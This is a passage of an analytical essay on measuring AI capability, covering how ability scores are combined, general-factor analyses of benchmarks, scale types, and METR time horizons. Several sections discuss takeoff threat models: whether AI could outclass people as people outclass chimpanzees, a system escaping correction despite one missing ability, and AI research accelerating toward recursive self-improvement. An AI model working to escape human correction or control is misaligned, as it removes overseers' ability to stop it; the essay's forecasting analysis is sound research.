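GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on three, so any positive weights put GPT-5 ahead, but the size of its lead depends on the weights. Adding up the points also lets an excellent score in mathematics compensate for a complete inability to store new memories. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that a system with such a gap is not general, whatever its average.

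One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0% and all the progress between them disappears. Fourati treats the average and the geometric mean as two members of a family:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s terms are the ability scores, and p determines how much a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the score of the weakest ability. Fourati suggests averaging the results from p = −1 to p = 1, which gives scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

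Fourati's geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of 0% because the calculation replaces each zero with one millionth of the full score. Replacing each zero with one hundredth would give about 39%. Tests can rarely distinguish no ability from very little ability, yet that distinction has a large effect on the geometric mean. If GPT-5's memory storage score improved from 0 to 3 points, its average would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean without the replacement would rise from 0% to 54%.

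The rules can also rank two systems in opposite orders. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth has an average of 90% and a geometric mean of 0%. One with half marks on everything gets 50% on both. Averaging suits a user who can choose tasks the system does well, while a geometric mean suits a job that requires every ability at once. A general score isn't tied to a particular use, so there is no basis for choosing between the two rules.

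### The weak abilities since 2025

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but other tests show that the profile has changed. The progress on ARC-AGI-3 suggests a large gain in reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gave leading models' inability to beat a children's Pokémon game as an example of weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Pokémon FireRed, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

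The same OpenAI article gives another example of a low score caused by the set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but scored poorly on these puzzle games. On the official leaderboard, no leading model got past the first level of one game. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of that game once OpenAI let it retain its reasoning between steps and compress its earlier history. Some of what looked like poor reasoning was a lack of working memory, caused partly by the software around the model.

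Vision has improved less evenly. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has trouble counting objects in pictures. When GPT-5 was current, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, published by AI Frontiers, called visual processing and continual learning the hardest remaining gaps, though it judged both tractable. Continual learning means acquiring knowledge and skills after the main training. Genewein and colleagues, who cite results from autumn 2026, still list it among the clear practical limitations of current models, along with very long tasks and robust planning. Retaining notes or reasoning during a game helps a model with that game, but it is not the same as learning from months of work.

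### A profile with no total

Google DeepMind's framework for measuring progress does not give a single overall score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors again include Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

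An evaluator would give several unpublished tasks for each faculty to both the system and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues illustrate such profiles only with hypothetical systems. They write that a system below the human median on even one faculty is "likely to struggle in at least some real-world contexts", and that one above the median on all ten should do well in many. They found few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

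The two lists of ten both draw on research into human cognition, but they differ in ways that support Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics and speed a tenth of the total each. The DeepMind framework has no separate faculty for mathematics and treats speed as a measurement outside the ten. DeepMind makes social cognition a whole faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues include understanding other minds as one part of reasoning.

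A profile also does not remove the need to combine scores. Each faculty covers many tasks, so an evaluator still has to turn several results into one percentile. Percentiles are also poorly suited to superhuman systems, because a program slightly better than everyone in the sample and one a thousand times better both outperform 100% of people. The framework can show whether a system is behind people on some faculty, but not how far ahead it is on the others.

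### A decisive gap without a scale

Rejecting a single scale does not show that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, but argue that AI could still outclass people as people outclass chimpanzees. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* adds that bottlenecks and plateaus need not occur near the human range. Biological brains have limits that computers lack. Human intelligence was enough to put people on the Moon despite its many weaknesses.

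The reply is strong because the outcome of a contest between two minds doesn't depend on the sum of each one's abilities. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, but this gives them no control over what happens to their caves. People's weaknesses often matter little because they can make up for them with other abilities. They can't sense electric fields in water, for example, but they can build instruments that do. A few broad abilities may be enough to work around many narrow deficits, and a profile view that treats each ability separately can miss this.

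The chimpanzee comparison shows that such a gap is possible. It is weaker evidence that AI will create one, or that people would be as helpless as chimpanzees. People design AI systems, can test them before release and own the equipment that keeps them running, while chimpanzees never had comparable control over humans. In addition, much of the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from language and accumulated knowledge, which both AI systems and their human overseers can use.

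The philosopher David Chalmers offered another reply in *The Singularity* (2010), arguing that an intelligence explosion does not require a single thing called intelligence. It is enough that some capacity helps a system create successors with more of that capacity, and that other important abilities tend to rise with it. If every ability in a bundle rises from one generation to the next, each generation outranks the last under any positive weights, even if the choice of weights is arbitrary.

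The choice of weights still affects the measured speed of improvement. Suppose two abilities both start at 1, and one doubles in each generation while the other grows by 10%. After five generations, the first has grown 32-fold and the second 1.6-fold. Their average has grown about 17-fold if they are weighted equally, but less than fivefold if the slower ability gets 90% of the weight. Without a common scale, the bundle argument can support the claim that AI keeps getting better, but "explosion" is also a claim about speed. Supporting that claim requires a particular ability or a measured effect, such as the speed of AI research.

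### Every ability but one

Both replies are harder to defend for a system that far exceeds people on nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities but entirely lacks the tenth. Under their scoring it gets 90%, because performance above the human standard earns no extra points. The geometric mean of its scores is 0%, and in the DeepMind framework a score below the median on even one faculty would put it in the weakest of the three example groups. None of these results is much help in judging whether people could stop it.

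If the missing ability is auditory processing, the chimpanzee reply still holds almost entirely. The system could not follow a conversation by ear, but it could read a transcript, and it would not need hearing to write software or plan an attack on a computer network. Being better at judging music would not help people against such a system, just as sonar does not help bats against people.

Long-term memory storage is a more serious gap. A system that retained nothing between sessions could not learn from a failed plan, while its human opponents would remember what it had tried. It could keep written notes, but GPT-6 Astra's lower score on ARC-AGI-3 with notes alone suggests that these are an imperfect substitute. A person or another program might also supply the missing memory, and a system that is superhuman at AI research might build a successor without the gap, in which case the human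 advantage would last only until that work was done.

This system is a counterexample to the bundle argument's premise that all abilities rise together. The explosion could still happen if AI research did not need the missing ability, or if people could supply it quickly enough. If research did need it and people could supply it only slowly, the other nine abilities would go unused much of the time. Takeoff models with several variables represent this possibility directly.

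The chimpanzee reply is compatible with humans keeping a permanent advantage, unless that advantage is in something the system needs in order to escape correction and cannot work around. Schneider's warning applies here too. A system could lack one ordinary human ability, and so never count as human-level on a strict definition, even long after it had everything it needed to get out of control.

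## Whether AI abilities rise together

The choice of weights in a capability score matters less when abilities rise and fall together, and benchmark results can show how closely they do. If one number is enough to describe a model, its score on one benchmark should predict its scores on the rest.

A simple check is whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means they do, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI compared every pair among 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was only modestly higher for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, than for pairs from different categories (0.79 versus 0.68).

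The choice of models affects these figures. METR's time horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks can disagree more when they cover only models of a similar age.

### Principal components and item response theory

Principal component analysis works on a whole table of models and benchmarks at once. It finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, which is the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If n benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is

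(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If ten benchmarks each correlate at 0.7 with the others, the first principal component explains 73% of the variance in scores. If the benchmarks are unrelated, it explains 10%, though chance correlations raise that figure when few models are tested. Researchers therefore compare each component with those from random or scrambled data of the same size. Factor analysis is a closely related method that first sets aside the variation specific to each test.

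Psychologists have long used both methods on people. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor underlies performance on all of them. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), the first component typically captures 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores on a set of tests.

Item response theory, another method from psychology, models answers to individual questions. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. The method estimates difficulty and ability together, so it can compare people who took different exams, as long as the exams share enough questions or test-takers.

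The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give its equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve.

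In their fit, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, on a scale where WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The equation predicts scores of 83% and 93% on that test. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 5, it would predict about 0.5% for GPT-4 and 50% for GPT-5. The same pair of capabilities therefore accounts for a gap of 10 percentage points on the easy test and about 50 on the hard one.

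A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by adjusting them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models that took several tests link the benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. Epoch AI's published index now uses 41 benchmarks and a more readable scale. A ten-point gap may not mean the same thing everywhere on that scale.

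Unlike ordinary item response theory, the index uses a model's average score on each benchmark instead of its answers to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its influence, which is another source of arbitrary weighting. The effect on the ranking seems moderate. *Messier* (2026) applies the Rasch model to results on individual tasks, and its ranking of 74 models has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the index.

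### How well one number predicts scores

A fitting procedure will produce a capability number for every model whether or not one number is enough, so the evidence for a single scale has to come from how well the index's numbers reproduce the benchmark scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounts for 81% of the variation on average, and for those with more than 25 it accounts for 71%. The fit had already used these scores, which makes them easier to match than new ones. Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity and to see whether it would be informative, and they do not believe that it fully describes a model.

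Other researchers have found a dominant dimension in quite different data. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models in a 2024 study, which Krakauer summarises. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and a test against random data supported a single factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers much of the data behind the index. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) uses individual questions, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) uses tests of agents, which take many actions to complete a task.

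| Analysis | Data | Variance captured by the main dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores, benchmarks from 2023 onwards | About half |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | Individual questions from many benchmarks | Almost 70% |
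| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 8 models, 54 benchmarks for agents | 74% |

Most of these shares are higher than the human ones. But the comparison overstates how closely AI abilities are linked relative to human ones, because models released several years apart differ more in ability than the people in a sample usually do. A share of the variance also doesn't measure how far off a forecaster's prediction would be.

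Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured that error directly in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026). They collected 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Half of their predictions were within 4.6 percentage points of the true score. For 27 models newer than the data behind the predictions, five known scores were enough to predict the rest with a median error of 4.8 points.

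This is about as accurate as the data allow, since a change in the software around a model can shift its score by more than five points. It is still too coarse to separate close rivals, which often differ by less than that. The method worked best with two numbers per model, though a single number captures most of the difference between weak and strong models.

### What the second number measures

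Epoch AI found a second component that was barely larger than chance would produce. It gives positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The errors of the one-number equation show the same pattern. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and overestimated the scores of several Claude models on a benchmark that uses images.

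The pattern lasted, at least for coding. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general index with its indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude models did better at software engineering than their general index would suggest. Their shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics index was within a point of the general one for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Because the method rescales each subject to the level of the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, these indices can show that a model is unusually good at one subject, but not that AI as a whole is improving faster in it.

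A second dimension can reflect a model's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and passes it information, rather than an ability of the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* first compares eight models in the same harness, and the first component explains 74% of the variance. When the data include several harnesses, that share falls to 67%, and a second component, which explains 10%, reflects the harness. An index that credits each score to the model alone would count part of this effect as a difference in capability.

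*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard answered individual questions from six benchmarks. It compared six possible structures and chose one in which each answer depends on a general ability and an ability specific to that benchmark. A tenfold increase in model size raised the general ability by 1.05 units and the ability specific to a knowledge test by 0.52 units, but changed the other five benchmark-specific abilities by only −0.08 to 0.13.

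Some of those specific abilities depended much more on later training. Models tuned to follow instructions were 1.82 units higher on the ability specific to an instruction-following test and 1.03 units lower on the ability specific to a test of informal reasoning, though the second estimate was less stable. If the trade-off is real, a developer can raise a model's general score while making it worse at a particular skill.

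Hardy and colleagues therefore call the assumption of a single dimension untenable, although their measure of general ability ranks models much as the leaderboard does, with a correlation of 0.86. The agreement is weakest at the top, where only one of the models in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% for general ability. Many entries were variations on a few base models, and their makers could see the tests they were competing on, so the problem may be smaller among models that companies build from scratch. But arguments about takeoff mostly concern the leading models, and a high overall correlation does not guarantee that those models are ranked correctly.

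### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming, the first component captured 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It captured 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

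The last figure comes from only four models, so it is very weak evidence. Krakauer calculates that scrambled scores for seven models would produce a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty, and this would happen more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor. When Krakauer pools the models from all periods, the first component explains more than 90% of the variance throughout, but pooling brings back the large gap between old and new models, which could hide a recent change.

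Krakauer also finds that when the general factor is removed from scores on five benchmarks, seven of the ten correlations become negative, and interprets this as a sign that some skills improve at the expense of others. Much of this pattern follows mathematically from removing the factor. The general factor gives the five benchmarks nearly equal weights, so the remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. That forces the average correlation close to −0.25, and Krakauer's average is −0.24. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

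The number of factors depends on which models and tests researchers include, which is another reason for caution. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in data on 29 models. Ilić and Gignac later found one, and Epoch AI found two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in which models are studied and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. Leaving out a test can hide a separate ability. For example, when Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, a classic puzzle test, as images, the scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks (a correlation of 0.09), although the sample was very small.

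### An index with four axes

An extended version of the index from September 2026 scores each model on four abilities and places people on the same scales, from the average adult to committees of experts. Most people find visual puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. This is the clearest failure of a single scale, which cannot rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

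In this version, a weighted sum of the four abilities takes the place of C in the index's equation, and every benchmark has its own weights. Its makers named the axes after the benchmarks that depend on them most purely:

- Fluid intelligence, from visual puzzles such as the first two generations of ARC-AGI.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning, from questions in chemistry, biology and advanced mathematics.
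- Agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as freelance projects and software engineering.
- Legacy question answering, from older tests that few developers still report.

Four axes predicted left-out scores far better than one did, by about thirty times the margin of error. Part of this advantage comes from including people in the data, because their scores are especially hard to fit on a single axis designed for AI models. The result therefore supports the claim that people and AI systems have different ability profiles more strongly than the claim that AI systems differ from one another in four ways.

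The date when AI passes human experts varies widely by axis. On scientific knowledge, the leading models had passed every group of people by the end of August 2026. On agentic tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist, and if the trend continued, they would pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. On visual puzzles, they had probably passed the average adult but would not reach an expert until spring 2027 or the best individuals until mid-2028. The puzzle forecast may already be out of date, since leading models came close to the maximum score on the newer ARC-AGI-3 games in November.

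AI's lead in science also means less than it seems to. On one set of chemistry questions, the best model scored 81% and people with doctorates in the field scored 43%. The questions cover all of chemistry, so they test broad recall more than research skill.

The data behind the four axes are thin. They fill only 6% of the table, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs using only the scores produced different sets of axes, so the fit needed the added assumptions that experts are at least as good as non-experts at every skill and that a new version of a model usually improves on the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places, which moved the crossing dates by months or years. With three axes and the same assumptions, the runs still split into two groups, so the choice of four axes partly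 reflects what the fitting procedure could handle.

However, adding the assumptions to the four-axis model accounted for only about a tenth of the total gain in accuracy over one axis. The data clearly support several dimensions, but they do not determine exactly what those dimensions are.

### Predicting success from demands

ADeLe does not depend on a particular group of models because it describes the tasks first. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding other minds. Level 0 means the question does not need the ability, and the levels have no upper limit. A puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might need level 4 in understanding minds and level 0 in arithmetic.

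A language model rated 16,108 questions on these scales. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and estimated the level of demand each model could handle on each scale. Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task demands more of the second ability than the model has. A single score could predict the failure, but it wouldn't identify which ability was too low.

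Zhou and colleagues also trained a program to predict success from the demand ratings. It predicted better than programs that used the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were not in its training data. The result supports using profiles, but it does not show how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using one number, because the comparison did not include single-scale models. The profiles themselves give more direct evidence, because two methods of improving AI raised different parts of them. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while logical reasoning, abstraction and social understanding improved in models that reason at length before answering.

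### Why the scores move together

One possible cause of a dominant dimension in the scores is that later models are better at everything. Krakauer tested this by subtracting from each score the part that steady improvement over time would predict. Among 19 models with results on five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Improvement over time explains some of the pattern, but models that score well for their release date on one benchmark still tend to do so on others.

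Size is another possible explanation for the general factor, since models released on the same day can differ in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor mostly reflects size. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several separate abilities, and the dominant factor disappears. These abilities also predict results on unseen tests better than abilities extracted directly from scores. If Kearns is right, the general factor should weaken as developers rely less on making models larger and more on training them for particular kinds of work.

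Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for why newer or larger models are better at so many things. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

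Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without separate investment. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data, which they would need less if improving one skill improved all the others. But a company might buy such data even if skills transferred well, because training on it could still be the quickest way to improve a particular product.

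Shared training data is an intermediate explanation. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which contain mathematics, programs, stories and arguments. Scores on two tests can then correlate because the tests draw on some of the same knowledge and techniques. Psychologists have debated a similar account of human intelligence since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping sets of small abilities can produce a general factor without any single ability behind it. Similar overlap could also produce a deep factor in AI, if it is so wide that practice on any large part of the shared material helps with nearly all the rest.

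### Abilities that nobody trains

The explanations differ most in their predictions about abilities that no developer has tried to improve. If the deep explanation is right, these abilities should rise with the general level. If the contingent one is right, they should hardly change until someone trains models for them. If shared data is the cause, they should rise when they draw on elements found in the training data, and lag further the less they overlap with it. No prediction follows from the fact that later models are better, because that describes the trend without explaining it.

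A good test would be whether the general factor predicts scores on an unusual task that developers have not trained for. Outsiders do not know what is in the training data, so they can rarely be sure that a task qualifies. The tasks that attract attention are also often the ones on which leading models do badly, which makes abilities look more separate than they are. The rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores is hard to interpret because it could reflect a general gain in reasoning, practice on similar games or the better set-ups that some developers used.

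Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still lists the cause of the correlations as an open question, but it offers some evidence of transfer. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that developers are unlikely to have trained on. Models also rebuild large programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Both results count against the strictest contingent view, in which every ability needs separate work. But shared training data could explain them about as well as a deep ability could, since rare programming languages have much in common with popular ones.

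Training has carried over less to learning from experience. Epoch AI has models play a long strategy board game repeatedly, and as of August 2026 they played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all from one game to the next. It is less clear how far training carries over to work whose quality is hard to check, because developers train mainly on tasks with a clear right answer. Epoch AI does not rule out that models have passed some threshold beyond which they get better at everything together.

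For takeoff, the important case is an AI system that works on its own successors. It would have a strong reason to make them better at AI research, which is the only ability that has to improve in the equations for recursive self-improvement. If the deep explanation is right, the successors would also become better at strategy, persuasion and practical science, whether or not anyone wanted them to. If the contingent explanation is right, each of those abilities would need its own data and training. The system could produce more software and mathematics for training very quickly, but it would have to wait for the results of laboratory experiments or long negotiations with people.

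## Whether capability has units

Even if one axis could rank every AI system, many claims about progress require more than a ranking. To say that progress is speeding up, a forecaster has to compare the size of this year's gain with last year's. To say that one system is twice as capable as another, the forecaster needs a level that counts as zero capability. Statisticians classify scales by which of these comparisons each scale allows.

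| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers allow | A claim about AI that needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Putting things in order | One model is more capable than another |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Comparing the sizes of gaps | Progress is speeding up |
| Ratio | Length, or temperature in kelvins | Comparing multiples | One model is twice as capable as another |

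Finishing places in a race do not show whether the winner led by a second or a minute. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees, an increase of only 36%. In kelvins, which start at absolute zero, the increase is 3.5%.

Most people take exponential progress to mean growth by a fixed percentage a year, which requires a scale with a true zero. An interval scale has equal units but no true zero, so on it exponential progress can mean only that each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the previous year's gain.

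Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that equal differences in score do not represent equal differences in general capability on any existing measure of AI. Getting from a test result to capability takes two inferences, first from the result to the skill the test samples, and then from that skill to the ability people care about. Imprecise inferences usually still preserve the order of models, so a model that scores higher on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics. They preserve the sizes of the gaps between models only if both inferences are almost as exact as a physical law.

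### Test scores and Elo ratings

A count of correct answers is a ratio scale only for correct answers, not for capability. Suppose one model gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four. The first has 50% more right answers and a third fewer wrong ones, and its odds of answering correctly are 2.25 times as high (3 to 2, compared with 2 to 3). All three figures describe the same results, but none shows how much better the first model is at mathematics.

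The value of an extra mark also depends on what the system is used for. An autopilot that chooses the right control input 99% of the time is useless, so nearly all the value lies in the last fraction of a percent. A system that made a major scientific discovery in 1% of its attempts would already be extremely valuable.

Elo ratings, used in chess, are based on who beats whom. As Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic number, a player's strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, and a 400-point Elo lead means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly while its strength grows exponentially, by 33% a year, so the shape of its progress curve depends on which measure is plotted.

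Strength has a true zero, the level of a player who always loses, and Lewis accepts it as a ratio scale of winning odds. In a game, being good is nearly all about winning, but in other fields a small, consistent advantage can produce enormous odds. A model that outscores a rival on 99.9% of programming problems has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming.

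### The curve behind the capabilities index

Epoch AI chose the zero of the Epoch Capabilities Index by convention, so percentage differences between scores are meaningless. In the first published fit, GPT-5's score was 66% higher than GPT-4's (2.65 against 1.60). On the present scale, which has a different zero, it is about 19% higher (150 against 126).

Moving the zero point doesn't change the relative sizes of gaps, so the index could still be an interval scale. But its intervals depend on the S-shaped curve that the fitting procedure uses to relate capability to benchmark scores. Epoch AI uses the logistic curve, on which a rise from 88% to 99% takes a 31% larger gain in capability than a rise from 50% to 88%. Psychologists sometimes use an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, on which the rise from 88% to 99% takes a 2% smaller gain than the rise from 50% to 88%. Both curves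 can fit test results well, so the choice between them can determine which of two advances was larger.

Lewis thinks the choice of curve has little effect on the broad trend, but that trend contains less information about intervals than it seems to. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much the same, even though ranks don't measure the sizes of gaps. A company could also make ranks rise faster by releasing a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one. A smooth line on the index is therefore poor evidence that its points are equal steps in capability.

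Changes in the benchmarks are a more serious problem, because researchers design new ones to distinguish between current models. Suppose models improve by 2 units a year at reasoning and by 1 unit a year at everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 1.5 a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight on reasoning to 80%, the index rises by 1.8 a year. Progress seems to accelerate by 20% even though neither ability is improving faster.

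Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the index's acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models arrived around then, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The newer benchmarks' curves are also about 1.5 times as steep on average, so the same gain in capability raises their scores more. The fitting procedure can correct for steepness only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape once shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive, and the models may really have improved faster.

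The same issue affects a recent finding about takeoff. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold acceleration on AECI, an index of benchmark scores at Anthropic. "Twice as fast" compares points gained at different heights on a scale, which is valid only if the scale has equal intervals. METR also drew on inside information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell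 how far the conclusion depends on the index.

The size of an index point matters less for the question of whether AI research feeds back into itself. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) divides this feedback loop into stages: AI with a higher index score supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort raises the index. If Epoch AI doubled the size of each point, each point gained would add more labour but take more effort to gain, and the two changes would cancel over a full turn of the loop. The loop's strength can therefore be expressed in labour alone, as the extra labour that a given amount of labour eventually produces. It is difficult to estimate how much human work AI replaces, but the estimate's unit does not depend on a choice of benchmarks.

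### Time horizons

METR's time horizon also has a unit from outside the test, an hour of skilled human work. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measured it on a set of 228 software tasks. People made about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR averaged the times of the successful ones. For the 29% of tasks without good timings, it used an expert's figure instead. AI systems then tried each task several times, and METR fitted a curve for each system:

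log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the system's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The system's ability determines α, while β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β). In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average β on the original tasks is roughly 0.6. At that value, a system with a five-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 35% of ten-hour tasks.

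Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of 719 minutes. Lewis points out that if capability were linear in time horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the gain is 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4, which had a four-minute horizon, to Opus 4.5.

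The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. But the argument does not depend on that figure, since any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole history before it.

A defender of the linear reading could accept the conclusion and say that capability is the amount of work a system can take on. By the same reasoning, a child who grows up to be a mathematician would have become many thousands of times more capable, because a problem that takes the adult an hour might take the child years. Lewis also faces a difficulty in calling the result implausible while denying that anyone can measure such gaps. Lewis answers that people can often see which of two gaps is larger without being able to say how large either one is.

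Lewis offers another explanation for the exponential trend. The time people need may grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. Steady gains in ability would then produce exponential growth in time horizons. Psychologists who time people on tests find roughly this relationship between difficulty and time. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers at tasks from METR's codebase, but few people would call them ten times as capable. The models' test results also fit this explanation, since each extra 6 percentage points in a model's overall score goes with about one doubling of its horizon.

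Equal steps in the logarithm of human time are not quite equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems with a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line. They found tasks that take people half an hour hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The data include no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so the curve could flatten or steepen again beyond that point.

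Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. They estimated each system's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithm of METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore track ability at software tasks well even where its values in minutes are wrong. The distances between the ability estimates still depend on an assumed logistic curve, as they do in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

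### What a change of measure leaves intact

If a measure A grows exponentially (dA/dt = kA), then log A grows linearly (d(log A)/dt = k). Ord notes that researchers often have no agreed reason to prefer either A or log A as the measure, and there may be no fact about which is correct.

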